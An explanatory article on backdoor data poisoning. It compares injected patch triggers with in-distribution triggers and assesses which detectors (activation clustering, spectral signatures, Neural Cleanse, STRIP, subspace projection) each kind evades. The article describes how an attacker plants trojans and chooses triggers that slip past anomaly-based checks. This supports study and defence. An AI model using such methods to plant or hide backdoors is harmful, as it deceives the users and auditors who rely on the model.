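# In-distribution triggers in data poisoning, and when they are harder to detect than injected patches

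## Backdoor poisoning and the two kinds of trigger

Data poisoning means changing part of what a model learns from (its examples, labels, observations or rewards) so that it learns something the attacker wants. Some attackers only want to ruin the model. Others want to plant a backdoor, often called a trojan, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so a user who tests it on ordinary cases has no reason to suspect anything.

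Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data. They can also edit a network's weights, the numbers set by training, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a research program launched in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

Whatever the route, the attacker wants two things at once. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended, has to be high. Clean performance, meaning how well the model does its proper task when no trigger is present, has to stay about where an honest model's would be. For an image classifier $f$, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two as

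$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ its correct label, $y_{\text{target}}$ the label the attacker wants, and $T$ the operation that puts the trigger into the image. A model that output $y_{\text{target}}$ for every image would have a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would reject it after the first test on clean images.

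### The patch attack

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described what became the standard case. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, supplies the training data, and accepts the trained weights only if the network's accuracy on held-back examples reaches a threshold. The dishonest trainer never sees those examples, but his network must reach the threshold on them and still fail on inputs he chooses.

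Their first demonstration used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and added one or a few bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy. They labelled each copy one higher than its true digit, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network, keeping the architecture the user had specified.

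A network trained without poisoned data misread 0.50% of clean digits. The poisoned network misread 0.48% of them and gave the attacker's false label to 99.44% of marked digits. In another version, Gu and his co-authors used a single bright pixel as the trigger to make the network misread one chosen digit as another, and tried all 90 pairs. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. Marked copies making up a tenth of the training set were enough for the attack to work. The researchers also found filters in the network's first layer (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) that served only to detect the corner mark.

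Before the attack, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every unmarked image, so nothing in the ordinary data could set off the backdoor. This also means that the trigger was foreign to the data by design.

Their second demonstration used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, which the network had to find and sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The attackers pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of stop signs in the training photographs, scaled it to the size of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, close enough to pass a check of average accuracy. But its accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs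 had dropped from 88.3% to 82.9%, which might have made a user who checked each class separately suspicious.

BadNets also reports a test with a real Post-it on a real stop sign. The network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign is little evidence of how reliably the trick would work from a moving car, but it does show that a trigger pasted digitally into the training images can still work when an ordinary camera photographs it on a real object.

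Both demonstrations use a patch trigger, a fixed pattern that the attacker pastes into the input. Much of the later work on attacks and defences was designed with patch triggers in mind. The formula for attack success above also assumes an added trigger, since $T$ is a change that someone makes to the image.

### Triggers that an environment can produce by itself

The term "in-distribution trigger" comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting instead of from a fixed set of labelled examples. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated building. At each step it receives an observation, such as a picture or a list of numbers describing its surroundings. It then chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it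 uses to turn observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

The attacker's two aims carry over easily to reinforcement learning. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) formally states that the backdoored policy should act approximately like a clean policy on trigger-free inputs and approximately like the attacker's target policy on triggered ones. The attack success rate often counts episodes instead of single inputs. Poisoning looks different because the agent learns from an environment. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) compares a poisoned environment with the original and finds that the attacker seems to have to change the reward, because otherwise the agent has no reason to learn the attacker's behaviour. Attackers commonly change the observations too, but they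 don't have to.

In the formal description of a reinforcement learning environment, $\Omega$ is the set of all observations that the environment can produce. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that belong to $\Omega$, and a "simple" trigger as a pattern in observations outside it. Multiplying every number in the agent's observation by a constant gives a simple trigger, and so does recolouring the top right pixel of the screen when the game never draws that colour there. Later work, including Ashcraft's own, calls these out-of-distribution triggers, and patch triggers are the best-known examples.

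Their example of an in-distribution trigger comes from Breakout, the Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the agent receives four numbers at each step: the ball's speed, direction and location, and the paddle's location. The attacker picks one speed, one direction and one location, and trains the agent to misbehave when the ball has exactly those three values. The game can produce every such observation in normal play, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the screen or the data on their way to the agent, and someone watching the game at that moment would see a ball in flight.

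A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, had made nearly the same distinction for models that classify images or text. In their account, inputs with a pixel-pattern trigger never occur among ordinary inputs, whereas inputs that trigger what they call a semantic backdoor already do. For example, people already write film reviews that mention Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered with the training code of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that it labelled any review containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive.

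### Possible, frequent, ordinary-looking

A pattern is in $\Omega$ if the source can produce it at all, and otherwise it is not. Writers on backdoors often confuse membership with how often the source produces the pattern or whether the pattern looks ordinary to a person, which can lead to mistakes in arguments about detection. $\Omega$ is only a set, so it contains no information about frequency. Before defining in-distribution triggers by $\Omega$, Ashcraft and Karra introduce them informally as changes "not anomalous to the environment", which could mean that the source can produce them, that it produces them often, or that they look ordinary to a person.

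The yellow sticker shows how much these can differ. A camera driving through a city can capture a stop sign with a Post-it on it, and in 2017 a camera did. The frequency is close to zero, since hardly anyone leaves notes on stop signs. But a Post-it is an everyday object in a slightly odd place, and most drivers would not give it a thought. Ashcraft and colleagues class the sticker, like the corner pixels, as out-of-distribution, because in that passage they apply the term to any trigger outside what one would expect to see, or does see, in the training, test and deployment data. The sticker is in-distribution under the 2021 definition if the source is a street camera. Neither classification is a mistake, but whether a detection result for sticker triggers counts for or against the claim about in-distribution triggers depends on which definition one adopts.

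| Pattern | Possible? | Frequent? | Ordinary to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit | No, the corner is always dark | Never occurs | Easy to miss, odd once noticed |
| Post-it on a stop sign | Yes for a street camera | Very rare | Mostly |
| One ball location, speed and direction in Breakout | Yes | Depends on how finely the game records them | Yes |
| "Ed Wood" in a film review | Yes | Rare | Yes |

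An attacker wants a trigger to be rare because one that appears often exposes the backdoor. Under the *trojan* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment for the attack to be effective. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov derive the same condition by arguing that the intended task and the attacker's task require different answers on triggered inputs, so the model can be accurate at both only if such inputs are a small share of the total.

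If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, and the backdoored model is otherwise as good as a clean one, its measured accuracy falls by at most $q$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the drop is at most 0.1 percentage points, too small to notice. But a test set of 5,000 cases would contain about five triggered inputs on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%. Reading the individual errors could therefore reveal a backdoor that the overall score hides. For example, the film-review model's 5,000 test reviews included a few that mentioned Ed Wood, and its overall accuracy went from 91.4% to 91.3%.

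Possibility is harder to use as a test for in-distribution triggers when time or continuous quantities are involved. If a game measures the ball's speed as a continuous quantity, any exact speed has probability zero, so a workable trigger needs a small range around each value. Ashcraft and colleagues encountered a harder case in a simulation of a robot among moving blocks, where the trigger was two blocks keeping fixed positions relative to the robot as it moved. The blocks could be in those positions by chance in any single frame, but they would almost never follow the robot through a whole series of frames. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that a series with any probability above zero should count as in-distribution, but they are unsure about series with probability zero. They note that the question did not arise for their own agents, which received only one observation at a time. It would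 arise for an agent with a memory.

Other terms in the literature don't match these distinctions neatly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a trigger "semantic" if the feature can be present without the attacker's help, so their definition concerns possibility. Abbasi and colleagues use the word for naturally occurring attributes that carry a meaning, such as glasses or the colour of clothes, which is closer to a definition based on appearance. Their survey classes stickers both as patch triggers and, if they have "plausible semantics", as semantic ones.

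A physical trigger is an object in the scene that reaches the model through the sensor. "Physical" describes only how the trigger is delivered, so the object can be common, such as sunglasses, or unusual, such as a custom-printed pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group physical triggers with pixel patterns because the attacker has to introduce the trigger in both cases.

"Natural" is the least precise of these names. The same survey uses it for reflections that an attacker adds to a picture to imitate a window pane, where it describes how the image looks, and for objects that already occur together in large photograph collections, where it describes whether and how often the objects appear together. A natural trojan is different from both. It is a pattern that works like a trigger in a model that nobody poisoned.

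Papers fairly often blur the distinction that Ashcraft and Karra wanted to draw between in-distribution triggers and injected patches. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, includes both a coloured patch in an image and a red sports car in a video among the "anomalous elements" that can serve as triggers. But any road camera will eventually record a red sports car, so the car is at most unusual, and not an anomaly in the same sense as the patch.

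### What the attacker has to do at deployment

Once the backdoor is planted, someone or something must still produce the trigger while the model is in use. The two kinds of trigger differ greatly in what this requires.

A digital patch has to be added after the sensor records the scene and before the model receives the data. The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents depended on an intermediary who altered each observation between the environment and the agent. Ashcraft and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for most systems. An intruder who controls what a robot's software receives from its camera can also do plenty of damage without a backdoor. The attacker could instead create the pattern in the physical world. This has almost no chance of working for the MNIST trigger, because he would have to write or print marks on an envelope that scan as exactly the right bright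 pixels. The sticker on the road sign is more likely to work, but viewing angle, lighting, the make of camera and image processing all change how it looks to the network.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) addresses this difficulty on a real robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3. The attacker can lay printed patches on the floor but cannot control the robot's other sensor readings, which differ from run to run. The same patch is therefore part of a different overall observation each time, which makes a single fixed pattern unreliable. The paper's solution is to train a generator to produce a family of patches that set off the backdoor under varying conditions. An attacker can thus deliver an out-of-distribution pattern through the scene without access to the model's data channel, but this takes a good deal of engineering.

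With an in-distribution trigger, the attacker can use things the environment already contains instead of tampering with the data channel. He can park a few obstacles in the right arrangement, put on a hat, or mention a name. In a game with several players, he can be one of them and set off the backdoor with legal moves, which need no special access. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) similarly divides backdoor attacks in reinforcement learning into those triggered by an opponent's sequence of moves and those that depend on an altered observation.

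The attacker can also wait for the trigger to appear on its own. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it treat anyone who wears a military patch as a civilian. Enemy soldiers would activate the backdoor by dressing as they usually do. IARPA describes this kind of trigger, which exists naturally in the world but is present only when the adversary wants the model to fail, as an alternative to one that the adversary controls.

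The drawback of this convenience is that an in-distribution trigger can also occur by chance, during the buyer's tests or in the first week of use, and expose the backdoor before the attacker has benefited from it. The corner pixels of 2017 did not carry this risk. An attacker who prefers an in-distribution trigger will therefore look for a pattern that he can arrange easily but that rarely occurs by chance. Combinations work well because they can be rare even when each part is common, as with the ball in Breakout.

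### Where a defender can look

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the model while it runs. Which of these the defender can examine depends on how they got the model.

Someone who trains a model on outside data can look for poisoned examples and remove them. According to the TrojAI documentation, this defense is limited because modern datasets can contain a billion items, too many to clean or monitor. In reinforcement learning, there may be no dataset to examine, so the defender would have to inspect the environment and its reward function.

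Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually has only its weights to search for a backdoor. Reese et al. (2026), in their report on TrojAI's results, name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main methods. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Retraining a downloaded model for a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained a network on American traffic signs so that it misread any sign with the trigger. After they retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

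The defender's remaining chance to stop an attack is at deployment, by monitoring the inputs or the model's behaviour and intervening. *BehaviorGuard* and *Plan2Cleanse* propose such defences for reinforcement learning agents. Deployment is also the only stage at which the defender may observe the real trigger being used.

Ashcraft and Karra observed in 2021 that detection methods typically rely on some form of anomaly detection. A pattern that the environment itself produces is not an anomaly, so they hypothesised that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect and therefore more dangerous. They use the word "hypothesize" in both the body and the conclusion of the paper. Their experiments were about planting triggers, and they did not run a detector on any of the agents they poisoned.

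The inference from "possible" to "not anomalous" also has a gap. A possible pattern can still be rare enough for a detector to flag, and some detectors look for oddities in the model's response instead of in the input. Four years later, Ashcraft and colleagues were confident that in-distribution triggers are easier for an attacker to activate, but they left it to further experiments to determine whether and when these triggers are the greater risk, and by how much.

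## What detectors measure, and when an in-distribution trigger escapes them

Ashcraft and Karra say that detectors typically rely on anomaly detection, and they cite five works. One of these describes activation clustering, which compares the activations that inputs produce inside the network, regardless of how unusual the inputs themselves are. "Anomaly" therefore covers several different measurements, and an in-distribution trigger escapes some but not all of them.

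In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) treat a trigger as one more feature of the data and argue that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They find four such assumptions in existing defences and describe a way each can fail.

| What the defence assumes | How an attacker gets round it, or why it is unrealistic |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that does not separate |
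| The trigger has a certain form, for example a small size | He picks a trigger of another form, such as a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | He leaves the labels of poisoned examples correct, so that they still teach the model something useful |
| Features shared by more examples than the attacker can poison are enough to learn the task | Many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few examples |

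None of these assumptions requires the trigger to be out-of-distribution. As Khaddaj and colleagues describe their work, Levine and Feizi combine classifiers so that changing a fixed number of training examples provably cannot change the result. This guarantee holds whether the trigger is a hat or a patch, but it covers only a limited number of poisoned examples if the classifier is to stay competitive. In-distribution triggers can still be harder for other defences to handle for indirect reasons, for instance because everyday objects tend to be bigger than patches.

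### Looking for poison in the training data

Activations are the internal numbers that a network computes while processing an input. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it, and keep the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. For each label, they compress each example's activations to ten numbers and divide the examples into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm.

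K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone poisoned the class, so the defender still has to decide if one of them is poison. The simplest test is to compare their sizes. In a poisoned class, the smaller cluster's share of the examples was usually about the same as the share that had been poisoned, whereas clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09.

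Chen and colleagues recommend a slower test, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and uses the new network to classify the cluster's examples. If most of them get their original label, the cluster is legitimate. If more of them go to some other class, the cluster is poison, and the attacker took the examples from that class.

With a tenth of each MNIST class poisoned by a corner mark, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels managed 58.6%. So even with a foreign patch, the separation came mostly from the trained network and hardly from the images themselves, at least at that rate of poisoning. (When a third of each class was poison, clustering raw pixels reached 90.8%.)

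Chen and colleagues attribute the two clusters to false labels. A marked 3 with the label 4 still has the shape of a 3. The network classifies it as a 4 from that shape together with the mark, but it recognises a real 4 by the shape of a 4, so the two produce different activations. This explanation doesn't depend on the mark being foreign to the data. If an attacker labelled photographs of dogs in hats "cat", the pictures would still show dogs, and there would be the same reason to expect two clusters.

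The reasoning does fail if the labels are correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. All of the altered photographs show cats, so the network never has to distinguish cats with hats from cats without. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the activations of the two groups may therefore not form clearly separate clusters. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits. The poison's activations were clearly separated from the rest, but those of the three merged digits were much less separated from one another. The retraining test would probably fail on the hats as well, since a network trained without any cats in hats could still recognise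 the cat. The correct labels cause this difficulty, so a patch pasted onto correctly labelled cats would cause it too.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the network's internal representation, but they give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Write $R(x_i)$ for the representation of the $i$-th example with a certain label and $\hat{R}$ for the average over all examples with that label. The defender subtracts the average from each representation, stacks the results into a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is

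$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

A defender who believes that at most $k$ examples per label are poisoned removes the $1.5k$ examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. As few as 250 poisoned images planted a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The scores picked out many, often all, of the poisoned images, and retraining brought the error on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's. In one experiment, they added marked cars to the "cat" class. The largest singular value of the class rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031, so the poison had created a dominant direction of its own.

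They also prove a condition under which the method works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, and suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction. Then the scores separate the groups if

$$\| \mu_D - \mu_W \|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

To meet the condition, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart at a poisoned share of 5%, and about 24 at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, but it shows that rarer poison is harder for the method to detect.

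The condition does not include the probability of the trigger in the original data. Like Chen and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found that their method did not work on the raw images. They argue that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label well, and a hat or a name that the attacker ties to a false label also predicts that label well. An in-distribution trigger can still make detection harder through $\sigma$. If many clean members of the target class have the same feature to varying degrees, they spread out along the direction in which the poison lies, and the poison has to be further away to stand out. For example, a hat trigger would be harder to detect in a class whose members often wear hats.

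Recent work still uses these scores. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the core idea is that the poisoned examples share a consistent feature. The name "Ed Wood" would be as consistent a feature as any patch. A topic that people can mention in many different ways might not be, depending on whether the network represents all the mentions alike. Some artificial triggers are designed to be inconsistent. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a generator makes a new trigger for each image, and they report that many classical defences perform poorly against these attacks.

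### Searching a finished model for a small trigger

Someone who has only the trained model can't cluster its training examples. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) measures the smallest change that pushes inputs of every kind into one class. The researchers judged it too hard to scan inputs for triggers, which can have any shape, or to find anomalies in a network's internals.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines for each pixel how much of the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

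$$x' = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For each class, the defender uses an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest mask and a pattern that together make the model assign images from all other classes to that class. This gives one candidate trigger per class. The defender then counts how many pixels each candidate replaces and runs an outlier test on the counts. If one candidate replaces far fewer pixels than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor, and that candidate's class is its target.

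The reasoning behind the test fits in one line. Let $T_t$ be the attacker's trigger for the target class $t$, and let $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ be the smallest change that turns any input into class $i$. Then

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The first inequality holds if the attacker's trigger sends inputs from every class to the target class, because the smallest trigger that does so can't be larger than the attacker's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might restrict the trigger to certain classes, as with the sticker that made a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and they propose an extension for that case. The second inequality is an assumption that requires the trigger to be small and most classes to be free of backdoors.

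Again, only the size of the trigger matters, not its probability. A yellow sticker that worked on every kind of sign would be equally easy to find whether or not it counts as something a street camera can record. But in-distribution triggers often break the other conditions. Khaddaj and colleagues give their hat as an example of a trigger that gets past defences that rely on triggers being small. A hat also sits wherever the head is, whereas the mask stays in one place for all images. The ball in Breakout is even harder to detect. Pasting a ball into the attacker's chosen position does not remove the real ball, so the optimiser would be testing a screen with two balls, which might not activate the backdoor. The outlier test would also have only three candidates to compare, because the agent has three possible moves.

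The right-hand side of the inequality can also fail, even for an unpoisoned model. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". If several unpoisoned classes have such shortcuts, a small mask is only weak evidence of an attack.

### Checking or cleaning inputs one at a time

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks images while the model is in use. It blends many copies of each incoming image, each with a different held-out clean image, and measures the entropy, or randomness, of the model's predictions on them. Entropy is low when the model gives the same confident answer each time. *STRIP* flags the image if the entropy is below a threshold.

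In the paper's example, the trigger is a square in the corner of a handwritten digit, and the attacker's target label is 7. When an ordinary 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's labels vary, but when the 8 carries the square, the model labels every blend 7. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall, across three image datasets and several triggers.

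STRIP relies on a typical trigger overriding everything else in the picture. It works only if the trigger does this and remains effective when the picture is blended with another. An ordinary object can meet both conditions. Gao and colleagues give the example of a pair of black-rimmed glasses that makes a face-recognition system identify every wearer as the same person, and blending in a second face should not change the result. They also report that the trigger's size makes no difference, which is an advantage over Neural Cleanse.

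A trigger made of exact values or positions is likely to escape because blending can destroy it. Blending two views of a room with obstacles gives a view with twice as many obstacles, all half transparent, and the attacker's arrangement may no longer be recognisable. If the agent receives numbers, such as the ball's position in Breakout, blending averages them, and the average of two positions is usually neither of them. The predictions then vary as they would for a clean input. An out-of-distribution trigger that depends on exact numbers would be likely to escape for the same reason.

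*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes its assumption about the trigger explicit. The defence is for a user who has downloaded a policy, lacks the resources to train another, and can run it for a while in a place where nobody will trigger it, such as an enclosed test track. It sanitises every observation, altering it to remove a possible trigger before the policy receives it, and does not try to decide whether a backdoor exists.

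Let $s$ be an observation written as a list of $D$ numbers, shifted so that the average of each is zero. From clean runs, the user estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers vary together, and breaks it down into perpendicular directions $u_i$, with the variance $\lambda_i$ along each:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top] = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$$

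The $d$ directions with the most variance span the "safe subspace" $E$, and the remaining ones span $E^\perp$. The user then replaces every observation by its projection onto $E$:

$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s$$

Bharti and colleagues assume that the attacker can only add triggers $f$ that lie in $E^\perp$. The projection of $f$ is then zero, so $\mathrm{Proj}_E(s + f) = \mathrm{Proj}_E(s)$, and the policy receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. What remains is the damage done by discarding real information. The paper proves that, with high probability and enough clean data, the loss in total reward is at most

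$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} \lambda_i} \; + \; \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the policy's choices can change with the observation, the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that shrinks with more clean samples. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The bound is therefore informative only if $L$ times the square root is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99. So in practice, the discarded directions must have almost no variance in clean play.

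Both of the paper's experiments fit this well. In a boxing game, the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger sets a byte that is always zero in normal play to 255. In Breakout, the trigger is a 6 by 6 pixel square in the top left of the image. With enough clean samples, the agents' scores with the trigger present returned to normal in both games. The projection loses useful information if $d$ is too small and preserves the trigger if $d$ is too large. For Breakout, the researchers kept roughly 20,000 of 28,224 directions, which leaves an attacker many directions that the projection does not remove.

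In-distribution triggers are a problem for this defence in two ways. First, the paper defines a backdoored policy as one that acts optimally in all situations that arise in optimal play without an attack, and differs only elsewhere. This excludes triggers that occasionally appear in ordinary good play. Second, a trigger made of things that vary a lot from one moment to the next tends to lie in $E$, where the projection leaves it intact. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, found that this happened with a missing tile in Breakout.

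$E$ also contains pictures that no game would draw, because any weighted mixture of directions in $E$ is itself in $E$. An out-of-distribution trigger can therefore survive projection too, if its designer knows which directions to avoid. Bharti and colleagues list the restriction to $E^\perp$ among the limitations that future work should address. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that manage mobile radio networks, still imposes this restriction and reports full recovery under it from as few as eight clean samples.

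### A calculation with two numbers

A small example makes it easier to see the difference between an unlikely input and one that projection can clean. Suppose each observation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with an average of zero. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second one of 0.1. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation is from the average, in standard deviations:

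$$d^2 = \left(\frac{x_1}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_2}{0.1}\right)^2$$

A patch that adds 1 to the second number moves the average observation to $(0, 1)$, where $d^2 = 100$. An in-distribution trigger that adds 3 to the first number moves it to $(3, 0)$, where $d^2 = 1$. The trigger's shift is three times as large, but about 61% of clean observations have a higher $d^2$ than the one it produces. For the patch, the share is about 2 in $10^{22}$.

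Suppose a detector flags every observation with $d^2$ above 9.21, a threshold that 1% of clean observations exceed. It flags nearly every observation with the patch but only about 4% of those with the in-distribution trigger, too few to be useful. Projecting observations onto the first axis also works better against the patch, because it sets the second number to zero, which removes the patch completely but leaves the shift of 3 intact. Projecting onto the second axis would remove the in-distribution trigger, but it would also discard the first axis, which holds 99.9% of the variance, and the policy would lose nearly all information about its position.

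The two defences can give different results on other triggers. A shift of 12 along the first axis gives $d^2 = 16$, which only about 3 in 10,000 clean observations exceed. The environment can produce this shift, but the detector would usually flag it, while projection would leave it unchanged. A shift of 0.1 along the second axis is ordinary, with $d^2 = 1$, but projection removes it. Being in-distribution therefore does not guarantee that a trigger escapes either defence. To escape both, it has to be reasonably probable and lie along directions in which clean observations vary a lot.

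### When all inputs are equally likely

A trigger pattern can be very rare without being rarer than the alternatives. It can therefore look normal without being so common that it sets off the backdoor by accident.

Suppose a simulated room has nine wall squares and the program paints each in one of six colours at random. There are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ possible colourings, all equally likely. The attacker picks one as his trigger. The chance that it appears at least once in a million test episodes is about 9%. Any score that depends only on the probability of the input is the same for every colouring, so a detector that uses it must flag every room or none. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned case above a random clean one, is 0.5, the same as guessing. A detector with an imperfect estimate of the probabilities will rank some colourings above others, but the attacker's could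 be anywhere in the ranking. Filters that flag improbable wording in text also use this type of score.

The argument covers single inputs in an environment with a flat distribution, and those conditions are fairly easy to break. A defender who keeps records can look for repetition. Among 1,000 random rooms, the chance that any two match is about 5%, and the chance that any three match is around two in a million. An attacker who uses his trigger three times in 1,000 episodes therefore stands out, even though none of the three rooms is odd in itself. Repetition is even easier to find in the training data, but only for defenders who can see them. Ashcraft and Karra often got good results with 10 to 20% triggered data, and counting would easily reveal a colouring that should appear once in ten million rooms but appears in one out of ten.

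The backdoor may also activate on inputs the attacker didn't intend. Networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, and 45 other colourings differ from the trigger in just one square. If all of these also set off the backdoor, accidental activation becomes 46 times as likely, or about once in 219,000 rooms. A million test episodes would almost certainly include at least one such activation.

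### Patches that hide, and traces that remain

Patches can also be hard to detect, so the comparison is less one-sided than the toy calculation makes it look. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well inside the network if the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues used single pixels among other triggers on the same dataset and apparently detected them, so detection seems to depend on the details of the attack and the detector.

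Attackers can also deliberately keep poisoned examples from separating from clean ones. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their method, because the attacker would have to produce poison that resembles the target class inside a network whose training he does not control. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, Qi and co-authors later evaded this type of defence with an attack that an adversary can adapt to it. The poisoned examples no longer form a separable group, so searching for a cluster or an outlying direction does not find them. An attacker therefore does not need an in-distribution trigger to escape activation clustering or spectral signatures. A test in which such a trigger escapes them needs to compare it with a patch of similar sophistication.

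However, any trigger that changes a network's output must also change the activations of its last hidden layer, because the network computes its output from them. This is true even when the trigger is an ordinary part of the scene, such as a hat or a wall colouring, rather than an injected patch.

The defender sees only one of the two responses. A second, trustworthy model would allow a direct comparison, but a defender who had one would have little need for the suspect model. Without one, the defender has to compare the response with those to other clean inputs, and it may look normal among them. If the backdoor makes an agent stand still, and the agent often stands still anyway, the action and the activations behind it may both be ordinary.

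*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) contains an example of this with natural trojans, which are patterns that act as triggers in models that have been through ordinary training. The researchers ran activation clustering on sets of images with and without these patterns. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. Presumably the patterns worked through features that the models already used to recognise the target class. Vyas and colleagues, however, found that a planted in-distribution trigger produced activations that differed measurably from those in ordinary episodes. In some models, a detector can therefore use the change in activations that a trigger must cause, but that change is not guaranteed to be large enough.

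### Which detectors the argument defeats

An in-distribution trigger escapes detectors that score an input only by its probability or its distance from normal data, provided that the trigger is at least as probable as many clean inputs. It also survives safe-subspace projection when it lies along directions that vary a lot in clean play. For these defences, Ashcraft and Karra's hypothesis that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect is right almost by definition.

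Activation clustering and spectral signatures can still work against an in-distribution trigger, since both rely on the mismatch between poisoned examples and their labels, and an ordinary object creates that mismatch just as a patch does. Neural Cleanse and STRIP can also work in principle, but many in-distribution triggers will be too large for them, vary too much in location or depend too much on exact positions. Monitoring activations and behaviour at deployment also remains possible, though it may fail.

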